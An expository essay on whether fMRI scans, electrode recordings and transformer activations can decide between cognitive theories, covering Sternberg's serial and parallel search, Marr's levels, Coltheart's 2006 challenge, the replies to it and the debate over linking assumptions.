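# Whether recordings of brain or network activity can decide between theories of cognitive processes

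## Cognitive theories, brain scans and network activations

A cognitive theory describes the steps by which someone does a task: what information they hold in mind, what they do with it, and in what order. It does not refer to brain regions or, when a machine does the task, to the parts of the computer. Psychologists have mostly tested cognitive theories against behaviour, meaning the answers people give and the time they take. Since the 1990s they have also had scanners that track activity across the brain while a person works, and researchers who study artificial neural networks can now read every number inside them. Researchers have long disputed whether either kind of recording gives good reason to prefer one cognitive theory to another. The dispute matters because rival theories often predict the same behaviour.

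### Two ways to search a list

Suppose a shopper has memorised a short list and a friend asks whether eggs are on it. The shopper might compare eggs with each item in turn, which psychologists call serial search, or with every item at once, which they call parallel search. Both procedures give the right answer for every list, so we cannot tell from the answers which one the shopper used.

Response times look more promising. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students one to six digits, one after another, waited two seconds, and then showed a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit was in the series and another if it was not, and made errors on only 1.3 percent of trials. Their average response time rose almost exactly linearly, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit, from a base of roughly 400 milliseconds. Sternberg took this as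 evidence of serial search, with each comparison lasting about 38 milliseconds.

Sternberg also concluded from the "yes" answers that people search the whole list even after they have found the match. A search that stops at the first match needs on average (s + 1)/2 comparisons to find a digit in a list of s, so "yes" times should rise half as steeply with list length as "no" times. The slopes were about equal for lists of two to six digits.

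Sternberg also considered parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together. If the comparisons vary in duration and do not affect one another, times still rise with list length, because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But there is a mathematical limit on how fast times can rise under these assumptions, and the students' times rose faster.

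The test's weakness is its assumption that parallel comparisons do not affect one another. If a parallel searcher has a fixed amount of effort to divide among four digits in memory, each comparison gets a quarter of the effort and runs at a quarter of the speed. All four then finish after 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds, exactly when a serial searcher would finish the last one. The test still fails when comparison times vary from trial to trial, as real ones do. Suppose serial comparisons finish at random at a constant rate u, the way radioactive atoms decay, so that each takes 1/u on average and n of them take n/u. Suppose also that a parallel searcher divides the same total rate u among whichever items remain. The average wait for the next item to finish is again 1/u, however many remain, and the average total is again n/u. The two searches also have the same distribution of response times.

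Around 1970, several psychologists built parallel models that mimic the straight line, as Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, and by 1977 theorems had established that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. In *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, Townsend (2016) was still objecting to researchers who inferred serial search from a rising line, which mostly shows that people have limited capacity. A flat line, however, counts heavily against serial search, because a serial searcher would have to speed up in exact proportion to the length of the list.

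Townsend thinks that psychologists can and should still use behaviour to tell serial and parallel search apart, and describes better experiments for doing it. One of them slows the comparison of each item separately. Suppose that making one item harder to compare adds 30 milliseconds to the response time, and that doing the same to another item also adds 30. Making both harder adds 60 in a serial search, but less than 60 in a parallel search that has to wait for both comparisons, because the delays overlap. The test assumes that each change slows only its own comparison. Still, a claim that two theories "predict the same behaviour" usually means the same behaviour on the measures that people have tried so far.

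### Marr's three levels

The standard terms for describing what such theories share and where they differ come from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes (here, whether an item belongs to a list) and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system takes and the form in which it holds the information during those steps. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can do the same sums, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the child carries tens in decimal notation and the calculator works in binary, and at the implementation level, because their physical parts are different.

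Serial and parallel search agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, where cognitive theories belong. Brain scans and network recordings are data about implementation. The same hardware can run different algorithms, each of which could also run on very different hardware. These data are therefore evidence about an algorithm only when combined with a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the implementation relates to the algorithm.

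### What a scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the most common way to record activity across a working human brain. It measures this activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and within a couple of seconds the blood vessels supply more oxygen than the neurons consume. Deoxygenated blood disturbs the magnetic field around it, so the scanner's signal gets slightly stronger when the extra blood flow flushes some of it away. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the typical change at 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the baseline signal. The change peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to die away.

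The scanner gives one value at each time point for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. Studies typically use voxels several millimetres across, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number of brain cells in one at about a million. Newer scans can use voxels less than a millimetre across. Speed is harder to improve, as *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* explains, because neurons often act in milliseconds while the blood responds over seconds.

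By Sternberg's figures, a serial search through six digits would finish in about 230 milliseconds, long before the blood signal from the first comparison peaked. An fMRI recording therefore cannot show directly whether the comparisons happen one at a time.

Researchers compare conditions. In the simplest design, a volunteer taps their fingers for 30 seconds, rests for 30 seconds, and repeats. For each voxel, an analyst then fits Y = Xβ + ε, where Y is the signal measured over time, X is the signal expected from a voxel that followed the task, β is how strongly this voxel follows the task, and ε is noise. The analyst subtracts β for one condition from β for another, voxel by voxel, to produce the familiar map of coloured patches.

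*Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) describes how the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders had the idea of inserting an extra mental step into a task and measuring how much longer people took. Brain imaging researchers adopted this logic but measured extra activity instead of extra time. They also inherited the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged, which *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* calls by its old name, "pure insertion". If people search long and short lists by different methods, subtracting the short-list scan from the long-list scan does not isolate the activity due to the extra comparisons.

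Even where pure insertion holds, a subtraction can fail to distinguish between the theories. Serial and parallel searches both require more comparisons with six digits than with one, so extra brain activity would be consistent with either theory. The experimenter needs a pair of conditions for which the two theories predict different patterns of activity, and deriving those predictions requires a linking assumption.

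There is also some doubt about what the coloured patches on brain scans mean. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned forty people doing mental arithmetic and a control task, and measured blood flow and oxygen use as well as the ordinary fMRI signal. Where the signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow rose by 6.5 percent and oxygen use by 3.1 percent, much as textbooks describe. Where the signal fell, oxygen use did not fall significantly. Across the tasks, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant signal change. A drop in the signal alone is therefore poor evidence that the neurons there were less active. This finding is less of a problem for arguments that rely only on a reliable difference between two conditions than for those that depend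 on which condition had more neural activity.

Brain scans have defects, but like response times they are measurements taken during a task, and there is no obvious reason to test a theory about mental steps only against behaviour. The psychologist Richard Henson defends the use of scans on these lines. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* reports that he holds imaging data to the standards that experimental psychologists apply to behaviour, in a form of argument called forward inference. Sceptics of this use of scans include Max Coltheart.

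Electrode recordings can address the original puzzle more directly than fMRI can. In *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data*, Li, Kadohisa and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects at once and had to look towards a target if there was one. Li and colleagues counted processing as serial to the extent that all the recorded neurons responded to the same object at a given instant, and as parallel to the extent that the neurons divided between the two. By this measure, processing tended to be parallel just after the objects appeared and serial later in the trial. The behavioural methods they review would not have detected this change, because they rely on the assumption that processing stays the same throughout.

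This is a real gain, but it depends on the assumptions that each neuron responds to only one object at a time and that a population of neurons divided between objects is what psychologists mean by parallel processing. A psychologist who rejects either assumption can accept all the recordings and keep the old theory.

### Inside a transformer

Artificial neural networks raise the same problem with much better data. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms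 the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

At the top of the stack, the network converts the final list into a prediction of the next token. The numbers its units take on as it processes an input are its activations. These change with each input, while the weights, which the network learned in training, stay the same.

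A transformer asked about the eggs on the shopping list could search the list in parallel or in sequence, and its architecture alone doesn't show which. An attention head scores all the positions it can see in one step, which resembles a parallel search. But the layers run in order, so a trained model might check some items in one layer and the rest in later ones.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept. The simplest case would be a single unit whose value is high at the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else. Such units are uncommon because many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction, which is a particular combination of many units' values. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should correlate with the concept and that strengthening or weakening the feature should also change what the model does with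 the concept.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read specific information from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might collect the activations for thousands of words, label each word as a noun or a verb, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new words, the activations contain that information, but this result alone does not show whether the network uses it.

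An *intervention* tests directly whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes some activations, or removes part of the network, and observes the output. For example, the researcher could increase the value of the "blue" feature while the model processes a sentence about a car, and check whether the model becomes more likely to mention the colour.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out a task together. The best-known example involves two attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Okafor" and, a page later, "Marta" again. The earlier head has marked each token with the token that came before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Marta". At the second "Marta", the later head locates the token with that mark, "Okafor", and raises its probability as the next word. This account is already a small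 cognitive theory, because it describes a procedure that can be stated without mentioning heads: find the last time this word occurred, and repeat what followed it.

### Two kinds of access

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that artificial systems offer a degree of access and control "simply not possible in biological systems". In their monkey recordings, Li and colleagues kept only sessions with at least five recorded neurons, and some of those neurons dropped out before the session ended. A researcher who has a network's weights, by contrast, can save every activation in every layer.

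The researcher can also rerun a network on the same input with the same settings and get the same activations. Human volunteers can't repeat a trial under identical conditions, because by the next one they have had practice and are a bit more tired. Brain imaging researchers therefore average over many trials and often over many people, which can hide differences in how people do the task. In a network, a researcher can change only one number, rerun the input, and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

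Some methods intervene on human brains. Surgeons stimulate the cortex directly to map it, and *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes a study that alternated scanning with magnetic stimulation from outside the skull. But these methods act on whole patches of tissue, and most imaging studies include no intervention.

Networks are much easier to measure than brains, but researchers still have to translate the measurements into steps of a cognitive process. A complete record of activations is a very large table of numbers at Marr's implementation level, and it doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the obvious units (single neurons, attention heads, whole layers) are poor guides to how a network's computation is divided. A researcher has to propose a division, guess what each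 part does, and test the guess. Barez and colleagues add that a successful intervention can still mislead, because a direction that reliably steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

Two theories can describe different steps to the same answers. The remaining question, for both brains and networks, is whether a finding about internal activity can give good reason to prefer one theory, even without proving it, or whether it only redescribes performance that both theories already explain.

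## Coltheart's challenge and the studies offered in reply

In 2006 the journal *Cortex* published a challenge from Max Coltheart, a cognitive psychologist at Macquarie University in Sydney, to brain imaging researchers, together with their replies. Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, claimed that no imaging study had yet given good reason to prefer one psychological theory to a rival, and asked colleagues who disagreed to name one that had. Seron and Fias (2006), in *How Images of the Brain can Constrain Cognitive Theory*, compared the challenge to a game that looked easy at first sight. The psychologist Mike Page (2006), who took Coltheart's side, wrote in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that most of the respondents thought Coltheart was wrong.

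### What Coltheart asked for

A successful example needs two cognitive theories about the same mental ability, each "expressed solely at the psychological level", with no mention of the brain. One theory must predict some pattern of imaging data, X, and the other must predict that X will not occur. Someone must then have done the scan and found either X or its absence.

The philosopher Adina Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, points out that Coltheart set a moderate standard of evidence. By this standard, a scan adjudicates between two theories if it makes one more credible than the other. It does not have to prove or refute either.

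Coltheart's other terms were stricter. Locating a process in the brain did not count, because he was not discussing that aim of imaging. *What can neuroimaging tell us about the mind?* (Roe, 2008) explains that both theories also had to be ones psychologists had seriously entertained, so refuting a theory invented for the purpose would not meet the challenge.

Coltheart's claim was about the studies done so far, and he allowed that a later one might prove him wrong. He also accepted, at least for the sake of argument, Henson's assumption that mental processes map onto the brain in some systematic way. This supplies a linking assumption. Roskies and the blog post *A trick question* (2012) both argue that, without one, nobody could meet the challenge as Coltheart worded it.

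One of the studies that Coltheart examined gives a concrete example of these terms. People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to report something else in plain view. Mack and Rock called this inattentional blindness, because they thought that people do not perceive what they are not attending to. Wolfe instead proposed inattentional amnesia, in which people perceive the object but instantly forget it. Asking people afterwards what they saw cannot separate these theories, since both imply that people will not report the object.

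In 1999, Rees and colleagues used a scanner to test whether people fail to read unattended words (blindness) or read them and then forget them. The Italian lecture slides *interpretazione dati fMRI* describe the experiment. Volunteers watched a stream of pictures overlaid with letter strings, some of which were words and others just consonants. If people read the words and then forget them, their brains should respond differently to words and consonants even while they attend to the pictures, but if they never read the words, there should be no difference. Rees and colleagues found a difference when the volunteers attended to the letters and none when they attended to the pictures, which favours blindness.

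Coltheart objected that people can evidently read words while they attend to something else, since a word printed across a picture affects how quickly they respond to the picture if the two are related in meaning. He also would not accept that word recognition had stopped without seeing what happened in the "visual word form area", a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to letter strings in general, including wordlike nonsense.

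The objection about pictures limits how far the finding generalises, but the finding still holds for the task that Rees and colleagues used, which may have been more demanding. The amnesia theory predicted a difference in that task, and none appeared. The argument's weak point is that a more sensitive scanner might have found one. Still, the result comes close to what Coltheart asked for, if it is enough to show that one theory is more likely than the other.

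Coltheart also rejected four other studies, including one of Henson's on memory. In another, Ramnani and Miall had asked how people predict what others will do. We might run a rough simulation of the other person's mind in our own, or we might apply a theory about how such people behave. Ramnani and Miall tied each possibility to activity in a different part of the brain. The results were much messier than that, according to Dean (2007) in *Can Cognitive Neuroscience Tell Us Anything About the Mind?*, and Coltheart concluded that they did little to support or refute either theory.

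### One attention system or two

Carlo Umiltà's reply in *Cortex* concerned attention. A driver can choose to attend to the left-hand mirror (endogenous attention), or a sudden flash at the roadside can capture the driver's attention (exogenous attention). According to one theory, a single cognitive system governs both, while in a rival theory each has its own.

Imaging studies had found that endogenous attention activates an upper network of parietal and frontal areas, and that exogenous attention activates a lower one. Umiltà took this as evidence for separate cognitive systems.

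Coltheart answered that Umiltà had said nothing about how the proposed systems work or how their organisation differs. He also tested whether the theories were psychological by replacing "cognitive system" with "brain system" in both of them. Nothing else in Umiltà's paper had to change, so Coltheart concluded that they had been theories about the brain.

Roskies thinks this argument is plainly bad. Replacing "whales" with "octopuses" would turn a statement about whales into one about octopuses, but the original statement is still about whales. She is right, and Umiltà's theories are psychological because they have consequences for behaviour, which a psychologist could test without a scanner. If one system of limited capacity governs both kinds of attention, keeping it busy with a deliberate search should weaken a person's response to the flash, whereas if the systems are separate, the search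 might make no difference.

The word swap does expose a weakness in Umiltà's argument, though. His theories specify only the number of systems, one or two, and he infers two cognitive systems from two brain networks by assuming that the numbers match. Roskies rewords the theories as claims that the two kinds of attention are "functionally similar" or "functionally diverse", and concedes that even then their predictions are rather vague. She thinks the scans do favour separate systems, but even if she is right, they show very little about the steps by which either system works.

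### Letters and locations in working memory

Jonides, Nee and Berman based their reply on brain-scan studies of working memory, the store that holds information for a few seconds while we use it. Alan Baddeley's influential model divides working memory into a buffer for verbal material, another for visual and spatial material, and a "central executive" that manages both. Baddeley's evidence was entirely behavioural, even when it came from patients with brain damage.

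Smith and Jonides (1997), in *Working Memory*, looked for the same division in the brain, using tasks adapted from Sternberg's digit experiment. In the verbal task, volunteers saw four letters for a fifth of a second, waited three seconds, and decided whether a new letter was one of the four. In the spatial task, they saw three dots, waited, and decided whether a circle surrounded a place where a dot had been. In a control version of each task, the volunteers could still see the letters or dots when they decided, so they could answer by looking.

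Smith and Jonides used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. They subtracted activity in each control task from activity in the matching memory task. Remembering locations activated four areas, all in the right hemisphere. Remembering letters activated seven areas of cortex, six in the left hemisphere and one on the midline.

Smith and Jonides thought that a neural difference between verbal and spatial memory would give psychologists a reason, beyond the behavioural evidence, to believe in separate cognitive systems. They said they were not primarily asking about the brain.

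Coltheart replied that the theory of separate cognitive systems had never predicted separate brain regions. He thought the theory would have been equally consistent with finding the same regions active for both kinds of material, so no result could have contradicted it. He agreed that the scans did decide between two other theories, one on which verbal and spatial memory use different brain systems and one on which they share one. But he excluded these because they were theories about the brain rather than cognition.

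He also said that nobody had defended a single cognitive system for both kinds of memory. If so, the example from Jonides and colleagues doesn't meet the requirement that both theories be serious contenders, which is a fair reason to reject it as an answer to the challenge. But as Roskies notes, the example could still demonstrate in principle that imaging data can favour one psychological theory over another.

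### The consistency fallacy

Coltheart (2013), in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, made the "suppose the opposite" test a general rule. Researchers commit what he calls the consistency fallacy when they count a result as support for a theory even though no possible result of the experiment would have been evidence against it.

The working-memory study looks vulnerable to Coltheart's challenge. If letters and locations had activated the same areas, someone who believed in separate systems could still have said that the two systems' neurons were intermingled too finely for the scanner to separate. Brain scans are coarse enough that this would have been a plausible reply.

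Smith and Jonides faced a milder version of this situation in the same research when they tested memory for unfamiliar shapes. They found activity in left-hemisphere areas that had been active for letters, including one involved in speech. They still concluded that memory for shapes has its own circuit, and suggested that the volunteers had sometimes described the shapes to themselves and rehearsed the descriptions. This may well be true, and researchers could check it by having volunteers repeat an irrelevant word aloud to keep them from describing the shapes. But Smith and Jonides could have given the same explanation if memory for locations had activated those areas too.

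The rule is too strict as Coltheart states it, however, because it looks at only one of the two theories. Chatham (2013), in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*, argues that a theory compatible with every outcome can still gain from a result if its rival made that result less likely. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

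odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(result | two systems) / P(result | one system)

The odds here are of two systems against one, and P(result | two systems) is the probability of the scan result if there are two systems. Suppose the two-system theory favors neither outcome, so that different regions and the same regions each have a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that different regions would have a probability of only 0.1 if there were one system. Finding different regions then multiplies the odds of two systems by 0.5/0.1, which is 5. Finding the same regions would have multiplied them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which would have been mild evidence against two systems but would not have ruled them out.

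A fivefold change in the odds supports the two-system theory, but it depends entirely on the figure of 0.1, which a defender of a single system could dispute. A single memory system might keep locations and letters in different parts of the cortex, just as a library with one catalogue and one set of rules may keep its maps and novels on different floors. Smith and Jonides also ran the verbal and spatial tasks as separate experiments, so the patterns could differ because the experiments did. If different regions are just as likely on one system as on two, the ratio is 1 and the scan should not change the odds.

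So Coltheart should have asked about a different theory. He asked what result would have counted against the two-system theory, but the value of the evidence depends more on how unlikely separate regions would be if there were only one system. Chatham grants that data cannot help when the probability of each outcome is the same under every competing theory, and thinks that this often happens because researchers have not developed their theories far enough.

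The fallacy is also a problem in other fields that use scans. *Developing developmental cognitive neuroscience* finds it in research on why adolescents are sensitive to rewards. The studies used different tasks and age groups and found effects in many different brain regions, but they seem to support one another because each fits some part of the same loose model.

Another example is the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that emotion inclines people to refuse to harm one person to save several, while deliberate reasoning inclines them to accept the "utilitarian" trade. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes a study in which activity in areas associated with emotion predicted utilitarian answers, apparently the reverse of what the theory implies. The researchers replied that the finding did not necessarily undermine their view, only an overly simple version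 of it. A theory can legitimately become more complicated in response to evidence, but if its defenders would have accepted either result as consistent with it, neither result gives much reason to believe the theory.

### Reading numerals aloud

Seron and Fias offered a case with better-defined theories, about how people see "7" and say "seven". In one theory, people always have to think of the quantity before saying the word. In another, they go straight from the numeral to the word without using the numeral's meaning. In a third, both routes exist, and circumstances determine which one a person takes. Coltheart accepted these as rival cognitive theories.

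Predicting scan results requires a brain area whose activity indicates when people are thinking about quantity. The usual candidate is the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. If reading numerals always goes through meaning, this area should be active whenever people read them. If reading never uses meaning, it should stay inactive, and if both routes exist, it should be active only some of the time. This design passes the "suppose the opposite" test, since an inactive intraparietal sulcus would have counted against the view that meaning is always involved.

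The area was active. Coltheart objected that it is also active in tasks that do not require number meaning, so all three theories can accommodate the result. Page reports that Seron and Fias had noticed a related difficulty themselves. People might think of the quantity whenever they see a numeral, without needing it to say the word. The dispute is about whether meaning is necessary, and activity alone cannot show that a process is necessary.

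Roe suggests combining scans with evidence from brain damage. If the intraparietal sulcus is necessary for understanding numbers, and patients with damage there can still read numerals aloud, then reading numerals does not always require understanding them. This would be a stronger argument, but Roe also recognizes that scans would add little to it, because a psychologist could simply test whether patients who no longer understand numbers can still read them aloud.

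### Henson's objection

Henson (2006), in *What Has (Neuro)psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?*, accepted some of Coltheart's criticisms of particular imaging studies but objected to the standard Coltheart applied, because he thought a single dataset rarely if ever settles a psychological theory. In his view, theories compete by something like natural selection, the ones with the most support tend to win, and evidence from behaviour, brain damage and brain scans can all add to that support.

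Coltheart had given two examples, both about reading aloud, of behavioural data that did distinguish between theories. Henson argued that researchers still had good reason to dispute both examples.

One example concerns whether readers turn letters into sounds all at once or, at least partly, from left to right. Some English words break the usual spelling rules early, as "chef" does, or late, as "ballet" does. Irregular words take longer to read aloud, but the delay is smaller when the irregularity comes later. A left-to-right process would explain this, because a reader who also recognises the word as a whole may have done so before the letter-by-letter process reaches the irregular part.

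Coltheart cited two more effects of position. People name the colour of a nonsense word's ink faster when the word shares a sound with the colour's name, and how much faster depends on where the sound comes in the nonsense word. A word flashed too briefly to notice helps people read the next word when the two share a sound, and helps more when the shared sound is the first one.

Henson pointed out that Marco Zorzi had reproduced the effect of irregular spellings in a neural network that converts all the letters in parallel. In Zorzi's model, the delay depends on how consistently a spelling goes with one pronunciation, and that consistency tends to vary with position in real English words. Kinoshita and Woollams had attributed the effect of flashed words to the preparation of speech. People pronounce sounds in order however they read the letters, so on this account the same effect should appear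 when they name pictures. Henson suspected that speech preparation would also explain the ink-colour result.

He did not go so far as to say that the parallel theory was right. Other researchers had argued against Zorzi's explanation, Coltheart had told him of further evidence for left-to-right processing, and Henson knew of no data inconsistent with it.

Coltheart's other example concerns whether people need to know an irregular word's meaning to read it aloud. He cited four patients who read irregular words normally even though their knowledge of meanings was impaired. He reasoned that there should be no such patients if reading these words requires access to meaning.

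Henson replied with data from 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. Patients with poorer knowledge of meanings had more trouble reading irregular words. Three patients, like Coltheart's cases, at first read irregular words normally despite some loss of meaning, but their reading of these words became abnormal as the disease progressed. Henson concluded that the evidence favoured the theory Coltheart had rejected.

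The correlation across the 48 patients does weaken the argument from single cases, because someone with impaired knowledge of meanings may still have enough of it to read with. But Henson's conclusion is no more secure than Coltheart's, because a disease that spreads through the brain could damage knowledge of meanings and a separate reading process at about the same time.

Henson's general point only partly answers the challenge, since Coltheart had not asked for decisive evidence. Henson recognised that they meant different things by "distinguish". His examples are a stronger objection to how Coltheart rejected imaging studies. Coltheart often did so by showing that the losing theory could explain the result after some adjustment, but Zorzi's model does the same for the reading times of irregular words. If those reading times still have value as evidence despite the model, so does a scan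 that can be ingeniously reinterpreted. Henson accepted that a modified theory could explain his own memory study, and said the remedy was to run more experiments that tested the old theory against the new one.

### The debate in 2013

In 2013 the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* ran a special section on what twenty years of fMRI had contributed to the understanding of cognition. By then Coltheart and some defenders of imaging disagreed less than their earlier exchange suggests. In 2004 he had set out an extreme position, that facts about the brain are as irrelevant to theories of the mind as facts about a computer's hardware are to theories of its software. In 2013 he wrote that imaging data could test a cognitive theory if researchers added explicit proposals about how cognition relates to the brain, and that the success of such tests would depend on how plausible those proposals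 were.

Wixted and Mickes (2013), in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*, were more optimistic but made similar distinctions. They thought that fMRI is often well suited to testing theories that make clear predictions about brain activity, but conceded that some theories make none. They also observed that many imaging studies aim instead to discover what a brain region does. Such a study relies on a cognitive theory to interpret its data, so its conclusions are only as sound as that theory and cannot be evidence for it. Coltheart made the same point about studies that aim to locate a process in the brain.

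Locating a process therefore does not meet the challenge, however well researchers do it. Asking whether two tasks use the same process can meet it, as long as the single-process theory makes separate patterns of activity unlikely. The studies of attention and working memory asked this kind of question, but their weakness is that nobody had said in advance how unlikely separate patterns would be under that theory.

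A study can also meet Coltheart's terms by asking whether a task involves a particular process, as in the case of numerals, but only if activity in some region is a good indicator of that process. Coltheart sometimes demanded too much of such indicators. One study treated activity in the right posterior parietal cortex as a sign that people were shifting their attention, and he objected that this reasoning works only if shifting attention is the region's sole function. But the activity would still be evidence of attention shifting if the region were active more often when people shift their attention than when they do not.

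## The assumptions that let a theory predict a recording

Coltheart's 2006 challenge was about what imaging had achieved by then. A more ambitious argument is that no recording of a brain could ever decide between cognitive theories, even with better scanners and cleverer experiments.

### Hardware and software

The argument rests on a comparison between minds and computers. Coltheart (2004), in *Brain imaging, connectionism, and cognitive neuropsychology*, used it to describe the most extreme position among cognitive neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works. Roskies quotes the passage, which describes the position that "no amount of knowledge about the hardware of a computer" tells you anything serious about its software, and that facts about brain activity are just as useless for testing theories of the mind.

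Philosophers have long discussed the idea that very different physical systems could be in the same mental state, and that mental states therefore do not match one to one with states of neurons. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, list it among the main arguments of functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than by what it consists of.

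Coltheart's comparison gives a good reason to doubt that anyone could work out a program from a list of a computer's parts, but it treats brain activity, which is what a scan records, as the counterpart of a computer's hardware. Suppose a computer looks up a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000. One program reads from the top. Another reads the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. The same machine can run both, so we could not tell from its parts which one it was running, but we could tell from a log of the memory locations it reads. The first program reads locations 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the second might read 500, 250 and 375.

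To interpret the log, we have to know that the computer stores the names in order, in neighbouring locations. This fact is a linking assumption, and neither program includes it. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, Caramazza and Coltheart (2006) ask what would follow about the brain if certain detailed models of speaking, reading and spelling were all true. Probably nothing would follow from the models alone. The same is true of the two search programs, but we can use the log to tell them apart once we add the linking assumption.

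### Where and how

Page makes a more careful version of the argument, in which a cognitive psychologist wants to know "how the mind works, not where the brain works". In his example, a colleague sends you a spreadsheet listing the stages of producing a word and the brain area responsible for each. The next day the colleague apologises that the columns were misaligned and sends a corrected version. Page says your understanding of how people produce words would not change at all.

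Page also argues that researchers should measure things about which their theories make necessary predictions. They usually don't record volunteers' body temperature, because their theories have no consequences for it. He thinks their theories often have no consequences for brain activity either. Some theories of reading, for example, have one route for looking up whole words and another for converting letters into sounds. These theories don't require the routes to be in different brain regions. Both routes start from the same letters and end in the same speech, so they might run through intermingled neurons in the same place.

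Page argued that a theory could predict a scan only if it specified which neurons carry out each step, where they are, and which other neurons become active without contributing. A theory that detailed would probably also make different predictions about behaviour than its rivals, so psychologists could test it without a scan. This mattered to him partly because an hour of scanning cost around £1,000, about a hundred times what a volunteer in an ordinary experiment received.

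The spreadsheet example shows that the names of the areas don't matter, but not that the pattern is useless. Suppose one row was for looking up a word when people name pictures and another was for looking it up when they read aloud, and a theory treated these as a single process. If the two rows gave different areas, someone might reasonably start to doubt the theory.

Page's demand for necessary predictions is also too strict, because theories rarely make necessary predictions about behaviour either. For example, serial search predicts that response times rise in a straight line with list length only if the average time per comparison stays the same as the list grows. Page accepts that psychologists have long used measures such as pupil size, and says the quality of their conclusions depends on the assumptions linking the measure to a mental process. So he and Henson mainly disagree about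 whether the assumptions behind brain imaging are good enough.

### Roskies's reconstruction

Roskies's reason for thinking that nobody could meet Coltheart's challenge as he worded it is similar to Page's argument, and has four steps:

1. A purely psychological theory refers only to mental functions, the inputs to them and the behaviour that results.
2. Any prediction that follows from the theory alone therefore refers only to functions, inputs and behaviour.
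3. Imaging data are patterns of activity at places in the brain, and a place is not a function.
4. So no purely psychological theory can predict imaging data by itself.

Roskies doubts that Coltheart meant to set an impossible task, since pointing out the impossibility would have been easier than rebutting the proposed studies one by one.

She fixes this by letting researchers combine each theory with a linking assumption, one of the things that philosophers such as Nathan and Del Pinal, in *Mapping the Mind*, call "bridge laws". The assumption might be specific, such as "this process goes with activity in that region", or a general principle. Either way, it is a separate premise, so the theory itself remains purely psychological. If theory A plus the assumption predicts a result and theory B plus the same assumption predicts its absence, the result favours A to the extent that we trust the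 assumption.

Coltheart accepts that there is "some systematic mapping" between mind and brain. Roskies thinks a more useful principle follows naturally from this: activity in the same structures is evidence of the same functions, and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. If Coltheart also accepts this principle, he has to accept that some of the studies he rejected provided evidence.

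The weak step is from "some systematic mapping" to Roskies's principle. Page had already described a systematic mapping that breaks the principle. In the auditory cortex, low tones activate one patch and high tones another, with the tones in between arranged in order. Most psychologists would say that a single process, detecting pitch, handles all of them. Henson had replied that we could count detecting low tones and detecting high tones as different functions. But then, as Page points out, the functions differ by definition and we learn nothing from the scan. Page adds that any two stimuli a person can tell apart must produce some difference in the brain, so we would have to keep adding functions as scanners improved.

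Coltheart can therefore accept a systematic mapping and still ask why different regions should indicate different processes in any particular study. Roskies needs evidence for her principle in addition to Coltheart's concession that the mapping is systematic.

### The weak and strong forms

Henson distinguishes two forms of systematic mapping. In the weak form, a process uses the same regions in every condition of one experiment. In the strong form, processes map one-to-one onto regions or networks of regions.

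The weak form lets a researcher argue from a difference in activity to a difference in processes. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, points out that it doesn't matter which regions differ, provided the overall patterns differ in the right way. But the weak form doesn't let a researcher conclude that two tasks involve the same process because they activate the same region, since it allows different processes to share a region. Roskies's principle covers both arguments, so it goes beyond the weak form, although she offers it only as a guide to what is probable.

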